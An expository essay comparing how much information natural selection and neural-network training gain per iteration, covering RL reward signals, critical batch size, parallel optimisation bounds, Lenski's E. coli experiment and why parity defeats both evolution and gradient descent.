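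Strong selection falls far short of this bound. Suppose one of 100 asexual organisms has a beneficial mutation. By luck alone, the mutation would take over the population with a probability of 1%. Making this certain requires log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The fastest way is to let only the carrier reproduce. Each of the 100 draws then uses 6.6 bits, for a total of 664, but they all pick the same parent. The population therefore gains only 6.6 bits, which is one bit for each unit of C and a hundredth of what the bound allows.

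When selection is weak, the gain can approach N bits per unit of C. Chance then moves the mutation's frequency up and down for many generations, while selection makes upward moves slightly more likely. Most of C goes into changing whether the mutation eventually takes over. Strong selection also changes how quickly it does so, which increases C without adding information to the final genome.

Weakly selected sites can together hold a lot of information even when each holds very little. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 sites per genome and free recombination. Each good site raised fitness by 1%, and each site had a 1 in 2,000 chance of mutating per generation. Without selection, a genome would have about 500 good sites, with a standard deviation of 16. With selection, each site was good about 67% of the time once the population had settled. That is 0.088 bits per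 site, or 88 bits across the genome.

The example concerns how much information selection can maintain, not how fast it can gain more. The cost C of maintaining the 88 bits was 0.0012 per generation. Strong selection could maintain the same amount by keeping 88 sites almost always good, but it would have to remove nearly every harmful mutation at those sites as it arose. Hledík and colleagues' formula for strong selection gives a C of about 0.06 for this, 50 times as high.

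The advantage of using many sites depends on recombination. In simulations with 10,000 sites, populations without recombination maintained less information than those with it at every cost of selection (C). Even with recombination, sites began to interfere with one another at a C of about 0.1, and extremely strong selection removed useful variation at other sites.

Hledík and colleagues also apply their bound to humans. With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, a population could gain up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify 10% of the human genome. They think so large a gain is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

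### What a supervised step can absorb

In supervised training, each example comes with the correct answer. When a language model learns to predict text, the answer is the next token. The loss on a token can be measured in bits. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, which is how much information the model lacked about that token.

In one training step, a model can't learn more about the world than the batch reveals. Backpropagation may compute a trillion slopes, but they all depend only on the batch and the current weights. If the average loss is 3 bits per token, a batch of 100,000 tokens reveals at most 300,000 bits that the model couldn't already predict. Some of these bits reflect arbitrary word choices that will never help to predict anything else.

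The loss curve helps separate the useful part from the rest. Suppose two people have identical untrained networks and the same training program, and one wants to send the training text to the other. The sender encodes the first batch using the network's predictions, which takes as many bits as the total loss on that batch. Both then train their networks on the batch, so the networks remain identical, and the sender encodes the next batch with better predictions. By the end, the total number of bits sent equals the area under the loss curve. Encoding the same text with the fully trained network would have taken fewer bits. The difference, which is the area between the curve and the final loss, estimates how much information the network absorbed.

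For example, suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 11 to 3 bits per token over 1,000 batches of 100,000 tokens. The loss is on average 4 bits per token above its final value, so the network absorbs about 400,000 bits per step, or 400 million bits (50 megabytes) in total.

The method requires new text in every batch, since a network can do well on repeated text by memorising it. It also tends to overestimate. If the learning rate is too low, the loss falls more slowly and the area grows, even if the final network is no better.

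The network also needs enough storage for what it learns. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4 at about a trillion parameters, which occupy about 30 trillion bits, and its training data at about 10 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 bits of storage per token, close to what the training signal could supply. But a network may use much of that storage inefficiently.

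Experiments with small adapters give more direct evidence that supervised training can fill the available capacity. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, determines the number of trained parameters. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), high-rank adapters learned from instruction and reasoning data as well as full fine-tuning did. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this tended to happen.

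### Training on outcomes alone

Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning often gives a model one reward per episode (a complete attempt at a problem). If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, an episode provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. Thinking Machines estimates that with thousands of tokens per episode, a model absorbs around 1,000 times less information per token from RL than from supervised learning.

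They tested this on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, has about 3 million parameters and performed as well as full fine-tuning, as expected if RL has little to store. But at 16 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold 48 million bits, so its success doesn't show that the model learned as little as 320,000 bits.

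Most episodes provide less than one bit, because an expected result reveals little. If a model solves half of its problems, each outcome provides 1 bit on average. The average falls to 0.08 bits if it solves 1% of them, and to 0.00002 bits if it solves one in a million. *bits per sample* (undated) points out that RL is inefficient because each sample takes more computation than in supervised learning and, for most of training, also contains less information.

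A rare success is still very informative. According to *sft v rl* (2025), a success that occurs once in a million attempts should change the weights more than one that occurs once in ten. By the same measure of surprise, the first provides about 20 bits and the second about 3.3. The average per attempt is low because most attempts are expected failures, which provide little information. The limit of one bit per episode applies only to a single right-or-wrong reward. If the model receives rewards for intermediate steps, the information can grow with the length of the episode.

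Evolution strategies (ES) have a similar limit. In the clearest experiments of Dailey and colleagues, each iteration scored 30 candidates on 800 problems. If a score is the number of problems solved, it has 801 possible values and provides at most about 9.6 bits. All 30 scores then provide fewer than 290 bits, and 500 iterations provide fewer than 145,000, or about one bit for every 48,000 weights in the model. The rest of each update comes from random noise, which contains no information about the task.

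Natural selection also depends on outcomes, and an animal's survival doesn't show which of its genes helped. With the figures that Hledík and colleagues use for humans, selection gains at most 0.06 bits of information per individual, similar to the amount from an RL episode with a 1% success rate.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the success of RL as puzzling because a single reward may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. Yet 320,000 bits could specify a good deal of new behaviour, so the arithmetic doesn't prove the conclusion some people draw, that RL can only bring out behaviour the model learned in pretraining. Even a few bits can have a large effect if the model already has useful strategies. For example, 10 bits are enough to choose the best of 1,024 strategies for solving a problem.

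Worden describes a similar effect in evolution. If a single gene had switched off eye development in moles but the genes for building eyes remained intact, a few generations of selection could bring back this complex organ. Evolution could briefly exceed Worden's speed limit in this way, because selection would only have to recover an existing design.

### A thousand batches against a thousand generations

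In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of tokens than natural selection encodes in genes over a thousand generations. They assume selection could learn only a handful of bits per generation in our ancestors, and note that gradient descent calculates a slope for each of billions or trillions of parameters. They don't calculate the difference, but the estimates above allow a rough calculation.

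| Process | Assumptions | Bits in 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, counting argument | Four offspring per pair | 1,000 |
| Natural selection, general bound | N = 10,000, k = 2, C = 0.03 | At most 600,000 |
| Natural selection, MacKay's model | 100 million sites that don't interact | About 10 million |
| Supervised training, early | 100,000 tokens per batch, loss 4 bits above its final value on average | About 400 million |
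| Supervised training, late | A million tokens per batch, loss 0.01 bits above its final value on average | About 10 million |
| RL with outcome rewards | 512 episodes per step | At most 512,000 |

The figure of 512 episodes comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with RL. According to Thinking Machines, its training took 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. The supervised rows are made-up but plausible examples.

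The claim looks right for early pretraining. The estimate for that period is 40 times the most generous figure for natural selection, so it would still be higher even if the area under the loss curve overstated learning by a factor of ten. The advantage is less certain late in pretraining, because most of the information in a batch is either already learned or impossible to predict. The claim is about batches of text. It would be much weaker for RL with outcome rewards, where a thousand steps provide at most about as much information as the general bound allows for a thousand human generations.

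Gradient descent's advantage in this comparison comes from having an answer to learn from at every token and a computationally efficient way to use all the answers at once. It doesn't come from the number of parameters, because a larger network has more slopes but the same batch gives it no more information about the world.

More bits also don't mean a better design. Much of what a language model learns is facts and turns of phrase, while natural selection gains information only about what affects reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares add that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks because it can change how genes build an organism, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed network.

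## Why the number of iterations matters

Three numbers describe the size of a search: its sequential iterations, its total evaluations, and the computation those evaluations use. The clearest evolution strategies (ES) runs by Dailey and colleagues lasted 500 iterations, with 30 candidates per iteration and 800 problems per candidate, so each run produced 12 million answers. If an answer averages 200 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 14 billion operations per token, that comes to roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

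With enough machines, all 24,000 answers in an iteration could run at the same time, but the 500 iterations have to run in sequence because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. A single iteration with 15,000 candidates would use as much computation as all 500 and estimate the slope at the starting point more accurately, but it would give no information about the slopes further along the path.

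### How far larger batches can replace steps

In gradient training, the equivalent of a larger population is a larger batch. Averaging the gradients of B examples divides the variance of the noise by B, so a larger batch allows a longer, more reliable step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculate how much the loss falls when the step has the best possible length:

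improvement = (improvement with the exact gradient) / (1 + B_noise/B)

The noise scale, B_noise, measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary relative to the size of the true gradient. If the batch size B is far below B_noise, doubling it almost doubles the improvement per step. If B is far above B_noise, two random batches give nearly the same gradient, so doubling B adds almost no improvement.

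Adding up the steps of a whole run gives a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples, E, needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, where S_min is the smallest possible number of steps and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples. If S_min is 10,000 and E_min is 10 million, the critical batch size is 1,000.

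| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 removes 90,000 steps and uses less than twice as much data, while raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 removes only 900 steps and uses nine times as much. Training takes at least 10,000 steps at any batch size.

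McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on eight tasks, and the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. The noise scale ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet, an image-recognition data set, to millions of game observations for a program that played Dota 2. It also grew during training, because the average gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the gradients of individual examples still differ.

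The noise scale seems to be a poor guide to the critical batch size of language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that its derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and its simple version also assumes equal curvature in every direction. They measured the critical batch size directly. From a saved point in a training run, they started several copies with different batch sizes, trained each on 2 billion tokens, and found the largest batch that did about as well as smaller ones. In models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude.

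The measurements still support the idea of a limit on batch size, and they show how to approach it. Merrill and colleagues started training a 1-billion-parameter model with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as the limit rose. The model reached a slightly lower loss than in the original run, with 43% fewer steps.

Longer training runs can use larger batches. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) finds that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted law as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. Ten times as much data therefore allows batches about three times as large, but still requires about 3.4 times as many steps.

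### Lower bounds for parallel search

With enough processors, some problems take very few rounds of computation. For example, a million numbers can be added up in 20 rounds if each round adds them in pairs. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) contrasts such problems with optimisation, where the number of rounds is much harder to reduce. Parallel processors can speed up the calculation of a gradient at one point, but that doesn't reveal which point the search should visit next.

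Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, prove this for convex functions with sharp corners, following a similar 1994 result by Arkadi Nemirovski. They divide the n parameters into blocks and give each block a hidden pattern of plus and minus signs. The loss is the largest of several terms, one per block, with each term shifted down slightly relative to the one before. Block 1's term is at first the largest at nearly every point the search might try, so the loss depends only on block 1. Once the search has found block 1's signs and reduced its term, block 2 determines the loss, and so on. Guessing a later block's signs in advance would require an enormous number of tries.

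After r rounds, the error on the worst such function is therefore still at least about

GD/(2√(r + 1))

where G limits the slope and D is the width of the search region. A method that makes one query per round achieves the same rate. Making n² or n¹⁰ queries per round doesn't improve it, and neither does access to gradients, since n + 1 nearby values are enough to reconstruct a gradient anyway. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

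The theorem applies only when the number of rounds, r, is well below n^(1/3)/log n, where n is the number of parameters. For a trillion parameters, that limit is about 360 rounds, so the theorem can't set a minimum for a run with hundreds of thousands of steps. It also doesn't rule out gains from parallelism when the loss is an average over noisy examples, as in mini-batches, or when there are so few parameters that one round can test a fine grid of points across the whole space.

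Networks usually have non-convex losses. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) extends the result to functions that become convex when you add a bowl of fixed curvature. Over a wide range of settings, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε measures how close to flat the final point must be, so halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds. Allowing polynomially many queries per round doesn't change this. But the construction needs on the order of (G/ε)¹⁴ dimensions. If ε is a tenth of G and the unstated constants are around 1, that is at least 10¹⁴ dimensions, about a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest published networks.

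There is a similar bound for evolutionary algorithms that use only mutation. Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, consider strings of n on/off switches and algorithms that test λ offspring per generation, with no built-in preference for any switch or setting. To find a particular target string, such an algorithm needs on the order of

λn/ln λ + n ln n

evaluations at least. For small λ, the second term is larger, so more offspring can cut the number of generations without raising the total number of evaluations much. For large λ, the first term takes over. Raising λ from 100 to 10,000 then halves the minimum number of generations but multiplies the minimum number of evaluations by 50.

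The usefulness of a large population depends on the problem. Suppose fitness is the number of switches that are on before the first one that is off. Progress then requires flipping one particular switch, which a random mutation does about once in n tries, where n is the number of switches. With 1,000 switches, a single offspring per generation needs on the order of a million generations, while 1,000 offspring need on the order of a thousand. Extra offspring beyond that help very little, because turning on later switches doesn't raise fitness until the current one is on. Lehre and Sudholt's analysis excludes crossover, which can combine improvements that arose separately.

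### Generations and training steps compared

Estimates often place the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages 6 to 8 million years ago. Chimpanzee parents today are on average about 25 years old when their young are born, and human parents are about 29. Dividing 6 million years by 29 gives about 207,000 generations, and dividing 8 million by 25 gives 320,000.

Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a constant batch size of 67 million tokens, according to the Kimi Team's report, *Kimi K2* (2025). That makes about 231,000 training steps. A final phase on 460 billion tokens adds about 7,000 more if the 15.5 trillion doesn't already include it.

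| | Iterations in sequence | Evaluations | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 pretraining | 231,000 | 15.5 trillion tokens | About 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Human lineage since the split | 200,000 to 320,000 | 2 to 3 billion lives | About 10³³, in brains |
| ES runs on Countdown | 500 | 12 million answers | About 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The figures for humans are based on rough estimates of 10,000 individuals per generation, 30 years of life each and 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain. The figure for Kimi K2 counts six operations per token for each of the 32 billion parameters the model uses at a time.

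The first two rows have about the same number of iterations, although their computation differs by a factor of several hundred million. So if human evolution since the split achieved something that pretraining does not, more generations can't be the reason. Gradient descent's success in pretraining also can't be due to having many more iterations than this stretch of evolution.

Similar numbers of iterations don't make the two processes equally productive. A training step can absorb far more information than a generation of selection (see the previous section). Kimi K2 also began with random weights, while human ancestors at the split already had ape brains. A fairer counterpart to the whole training run might be the whole history of nervous systems, about 600 million years. If generations lasted a year on average, that would be 600 million generations, about 2,600 times the number of training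 steps for Kimi K2.

An improvement also often takes more than one generation to spread. In Worden's sense-organ example, each stage takes about 130 generations. A larger population wouldn't speed this up. If each improvement had to wait for the last one to spread, only about 2,000 could have spread in the lineage since the split. Recombination can make the total much higher, but only for improvements that don't depend on one another.

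Kimi K2 probably couldn't have been trained in far fewer steps. Extending the fitted law to 15.5 trillion tokens gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens, roughly half the size the Kimi Team used. The trade-off formula of McCandlish and colleagues then implies that reaching the same loss would have taken at least 150,000 steps, however large the batches. If the critical size is instead the 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured, the minimum is 185,000 steps. Both estimates are rough, because they rely on smaller runs with a different optimiser and combine slightly different definitions of the critical size. Developers may also choose a batch size for other reasons. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical size from the optimal size, which gives the best final model.

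### Citrate use in the E. coli experiment

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment offers a rare chance to compare many generations with many individuals. Twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved since the late 1980s in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where it regrows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. All twelve populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* remarks that a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected them to reach their best fitness within a few thousand.

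The medium also contains citrate, a second possible food that *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to do so after 15 years and was still the only one after 30. The change came at about 31,500 generations. Genetic analysis later traced it to a DNA duplication that placed an existing citrate transporter gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen.

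The delay may have occurred because this mutation is extremely rare, so the population had to produce a huge number of cells before one had it. Alternatively, the mutation may become useful, or possible, only after certain earlier mutations. Biologists call this dependence on earlier mutations historical contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* defines it as a mutation's benefit depending significantly on the adaptive mutations that came before it.

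*Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) tested the two explanations by thawing frozen samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor evolved the ability, and neither did any of 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later generations evolved it significantly more often, so a change that made it more likely must have occurred by generation 20,000.

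A flask holds about 500 million cells at the end of a day. Over 31,500 generations, the successful population therefore produced about 2.4 trillion cells. The replays tested more than three times as many ancestral cells without success, so the number of cells alone doesn't explain the result. Unlike the ancestral cells, the successful cells had inherited changes selected over thousands of generations.

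However, the number of generations a trait takes to evolve depends heavily on what the environment selects for. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew *E. coli* on citrate with little or no other food and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The ability first appeared in as few as 12 generations, and mutations that improved it followed within 100.

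These results are less contradictory than they seem. In Lenski's flasks, cells that grew quickly on glucose outcompeted the others each day, and a weak ability to use citrate added little. On a diet of citrate, even a weak ability is a large advantage, so its carriers multiply and the next mutation has more chances to arise. Leon and colleagues also attribute the long delay partly to competition, because the successful population had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition subsided. The figure of 31,500 generations is therefore how long the trait took to evolve under a particular kind of selection, and is little guide to how hard it is to evolve in general.

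The innovation also changed the conditions for later generations. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that cells that couldn't use citrate survived beside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations before dying out. They lived on glucose and on molecules that the citrate users released. Earlier generations couldn't have adapted to feeding on those molecules, because that food source didn't yet exist.

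### When waiting times grow exponentially

The citrate trait arose by adapting an existing gene. Finding a new functional sequence could take much longer. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) ask how the waiting time grows with L, the number of DNA letters in the sequence. If it grows as a polynomial, such as L², doubling L multiplies the wait by four. If it grows exponentially, for example as 2^L, doubling L squares that factor, and long sequences quickly become unreachable.

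Studies of DNA that switches genes on and off often deal with sequences of six or eight letters, the lengths that *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* analyses for humans. A randomly mutating stretch of six letters matches a given sequence about once in every 4⁶, or 4,096, mutations. Each extra letter multiplies the wait by four, so a given eight-letter sequence appears about once in every 65,536 mutations.

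Chatterjee and colleagues make the target much easier to hit by accepting every sequence that differs from an ideal one in at most a set fraction of its letters. All sequences outside the target are equally fit, so the population moves only by chance there. The time to reach the target is exponential in the sequence length L if the fraction is below three quarters and polynomial if it is above.

The threshold comes from the four letters of DNA. Take a sequence of 1,000 letters, of which 400 are wrong. A random mutation hits a correct letter 60% of the time and always spoils it. It hits a wrong letter 40% of the time but corrects it in only one case out of three, so about 13% of all mutations are corrections. The sequence is therefore 4.5 times as likely to move away from the ideal as towards it. With 750 wrong letters, the two chances are equal, at 25%. Random mutation therefore pulls sequences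 towards a state in which three quarters of the letters are wrong. The average search time stays exponential even when searches start only a few steps outside the target, because many of them drift away.

Parallel searches can't make up for this if they start far from the target. The probability that a random sequence of 1,000 letters has at least half of them right is about one in 10⁶⁴. Chatterjee and colleagues estimate that fast-dividing bacteria have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began. Even 10³⁰ bacteria, roughly the number on Earth, would produce only 10⁴⁴ cells in that time. Recombination doesn't solve the problem either, because on such landscapes it shortens the wait by at most a factor proportional to L.

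The wait becomes polynomial if evolution can repeatedly start close to the target, which Chatterjee and colleagues call the regeneration process. For instance, copying errors might keep duplicating a gene that is two specific letter changes away from a useful new one. If the gene has 1,000 letters, a copy's next two mutations are the right ones about once in 4.5 million attempts. Most copies drift away, but each new copy starts from the same nearby point. The searches can also run in parallel because none depends on the results of another.

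Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, objects that the exponential result follows from the assumption of wide, flat regions. On a smooth landscape with a single peak, the wait grows only with the logarithm of L. For example, if every wrong letter gets a random guess in each round and selection keeps every correct one, 1,000 letters take about 27 rounds. Wilke also considers the regeneration process nearly tautological because it assumes that the starting points are near the target. He notes that point mutations around a nearby local peak could supply those starting points just as well.

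The criticism is largely right about biology, because the mathematics can't determine which kind of landscape real genes have. Wilke cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees, which suggests that some useful sequences are not far away. But assuming flat regions is less arbitrary than the objection implies. Chatterjee and colleagues allow slopes around each target and count a search as successful once it reaches the foot of one. Their result requires the slopes to end closer to the target than random sequences lie. If they do, the number of generations hardly matters, and a later section discusses such targets.

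### Evolution's total computation

Some forecasts of AI progress use evolution's computation as a reference point. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates that repeating the work of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history would take about 10⁴¹ operations. The estimate multiplies the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ operations per second. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, could by themselves account for the 10²⁵, with 10²¹ individuals each performing 10⁴ operations per second. By this estimate, Kimi K2's pretraining used about one part in 30 quadrillion of evolution's computation.

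Matching evolution's success with a similar search on computers could take far more than 10⁴¹ operations, the estimated amount of computation evolution used to produce human intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so they would see a history of success however unlikely it was. If evolution succeeded on only one in a million planets like Earth, a computer search might need a million runs of 10⁴¹ operations each. Abilities that evolved several times independently, such as problem-solving in crows and octopuses, are some evidence against extreme luck, but they don't cover the steps that happened only once in our own lineage. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the bodies, food and rivals that selection depends on.

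Evolution's total isn't a lower limit either, because most of those nematodes were not our ancestors, and natural selection favoured intelligence only where it helped reproduction. A programmer can select for intelligence directly, or use gradients where the objective allows.

The total number of operations in a search doesn't determine the number of iterations. A search could use all 10⁴¹ operations on a single generation of random networks and make almost no progress. Running 600 million generations one after another would take 19 years at one generation per second, however many processors shared the work within each.

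## Targets that neither method reaches by small steps

Evolution and gradient descent both build on partial success. For some targets, however, a nearly correct design scores no better than a completely wrong one. A three-digit combination lock, for example, stays shut even when two digits are correct. The standard mathematical example is a function called parity.

### Why every wrong guess scores the same

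The parity problem is to determine whether the number of ones among certain hidden inputs is odd. Suppose there are 30 inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the hidden set consists of inputs 1, 2 and 3. A guess of inputs 1, 2 and 4 has two of the three right, and it gives the correct answer when inputs 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A guess of inputs 10 and 20, which has none right, also gives the correct answer half the time.

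When the target is the parity of an unknown set of inputs, guessing any other set gives answers that have zero correlation with the correct ones. If each 0 is written as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity of a set is the product of its inputs. When the correct answer is multiplied by the guessed one, inputs in both sets appear twice and cancel, leaving the product of the inputs that are in only one of the sets. A wrong guess leaves at least one such input, so the product is +1 and −1 equally often and averages 0. The right guess has a correlation of 1. With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible sets, and all except the right one have the same fitness.

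Each example gives an equation about which inputs belong to the hidden set, and 35 random examples determine the set about 97% of the time. A computer can solve these equations almost instantly by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. Gradient descent and evolution have difficulty because they use the examples only through an average score.

### Learning from averages

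The statistical query model makes this restriction precise. The learner chooses a function Φ(x, y) of the inputs x and the answer y, with values between −1 and 1. It then receives the average of Φ, with an error of at most τ (the tolerance), instead of individual examples. One query might measure how often input 7 is 1 and the answer is odd. Averaging over about 1/τ² random examples achieves this accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples. Kearns, who introduced the model, proved that no efficient learner of this kind can find an arbitrary parity.

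A correlational statistical query is narrower and requests only the average of φ(x) × y, which measures how well a guess φ matches the answers. Different parities are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras the squares of φ's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities of n inputs add up to at most 1. If replies have a tolerance of τ, a reply of zero rules out only the parities whose correlation with φ is above τ, and there are at most 1/τ² of these. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query therefore rules out at most a million parities. For 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ parities, so ruling out most of them would take about 10²⁴ queries.

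Broader queries don't help when the inputs are uniformly random. Any query Φ is the sum of two parts. One depends only on x, so the learner could have calculated its average in advance. The other is a function of x multiplied by y, which is a correlational query.

### Valiant's model of evolvability

In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant used this theory to ask which mechanisms can evolve with realistic population sizes and numbers of generations. The target is an ideal function, which gives the best response to every combination of conditions. For example, it might be best for a cell to make a certain protein only when two others are present. The genome encodes the organism's current function. The organism's performance is its average score across experiences, with +1 for an ideal response and −1 for any other.

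One generation has four steps:

1. Mutation produces a limited set of variants of the current genome.
2. Each variant goes through a sample of experiences, which gives an estimate of its performance.
3. If any variants beat the current genome by at least a tolerance t, one of them replaces it.
4. Otherwise, a variant that is at most t worse replaces it. This can be an unchanged copy.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process gets within ε of perfect performance from any starting genome, using numbers of variants, experiences and generations that grow at most polynomially with n and 1/ε. A mutation can be any random change that a computer could make efficiently, including duplicating or deleting a stretch of DNA. The genome can also represent a whole population, in which case recombination counts as a kind of mutation.

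Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond only if all the conditions in a hidden set hold" are evolvable when the conditions vary independently and each holds half the time. Mutations that add, remove or swap one condition are enough, and they give about n² variants. The table shows how well a guess performs when it contains some of three hidden conditions and no wrong ones.

| Hidden inputs found | Target: all three conditions hold | Target: parity of the three |
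|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, each correct condition added clearly improves the rule. Even a wrong condition can help at first. Adding an irrelevant fourth condition to an empty rule cuts its error rate from 7/8 to 1/2, because the rule then responds less often. Once the rule contains all the right conditions, removing the wrong one improves it.

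Small steps do not lead to parity, the function that tests whether an odd number of the inputs in an unknown set are 1. In Valiant's model of evolution, comparing the performance of variants requires only statistical queries. Anything evolvable in the model is therefore also efficiently learnable from statistical queries, and Kearns proved that parity is not. If the unknown set is drawn from n inputs, either the population or the number of generations must grow exponentially with n, whatever the genome's encoding and mutations.

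In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable if and only if it can be learned from correlational queries, a theorem stated in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020). It is easy to show that an evolvable class can be learned this way, because performance is itself a correlation. For the converse, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes an evolutionary algorithm that simulates the queries. In outline, the genome stores the replies so far, and selection between variants supplies the next reply.

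The boundary stays the same when details of the model change. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that change gradually and to a version that limits how far performance can fall along the way. It is less certain whether the boundary applies to living populations. Valiant allows that biological evolution may be more powerful than the model, and Fidalgo and Ye (2025) describe the framework as largely untested by experiment in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*.

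The theorem also concerns large hidden sets. A population could find a set of three inputs out of 50 by trying them all, since there are only 19,600 possibilities. Valiant concedes that parity may look biologically unnatural, but says the theory predicts this, since organisms shouldn't depend on mechanisms that can't evolve.

### Gradients that hardly depend on the target

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that for parity, the gradient contains almost no information about the target, even though it has one slope per weight rather than a single score.

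Let p be the network's output, h the correct answer and ½(p − h)² the loss. The slope for a weight w is the average of (p − h) × ∂p/∂w. The target affects this slope only through the average of h × ∂p/∂w, which is a correlational query about the function ∂p/∂w. The Pythagoras argument therefore applies again, and across all 2ⁿ possible parities the gradient varies by only

variance of the gradient ≤ G²/2ⁿ

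where G² bounds the average squared length of the output's gradient. For 30 inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most G/32,768. Seeing it above the sampling noise could take about a billion examples. For 100 inputs, the limit is about G/10¹⁵, which is below the rounding error of the number formats that networks normally use.

A deeper or wider network doesn't change this, because the bound holds for every architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with enough hidden units to represent any parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as they added inputs, and at around 30 inputs the network did no better than guessing. The task is hard because the learner doesn't know which inputs determine the parity. If the task always uses all the inputs, a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

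*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result from parities to any large class of targets whose outputs are almost pairwise independent. Under the paper's assumptions, only a carefully tuned input distribution can avoid this result.

### Small batches and fine precision

The bound concerns the average gradient over all possible inputs, but with a batch of one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient of a single example. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small batches can learn parities efficiently if the network starts from carefully chosen weights that don't depend on the hidden set.

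*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how small the batches have to be. Let b be the batch size and ρ the smallest difference that the gradient calculation can represent, with slopes between −1 and 1.

- If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm that works from examples, including Gaussian elimination.
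- If b is well above 1/ρ², SGD can do no more than statistical queries can.

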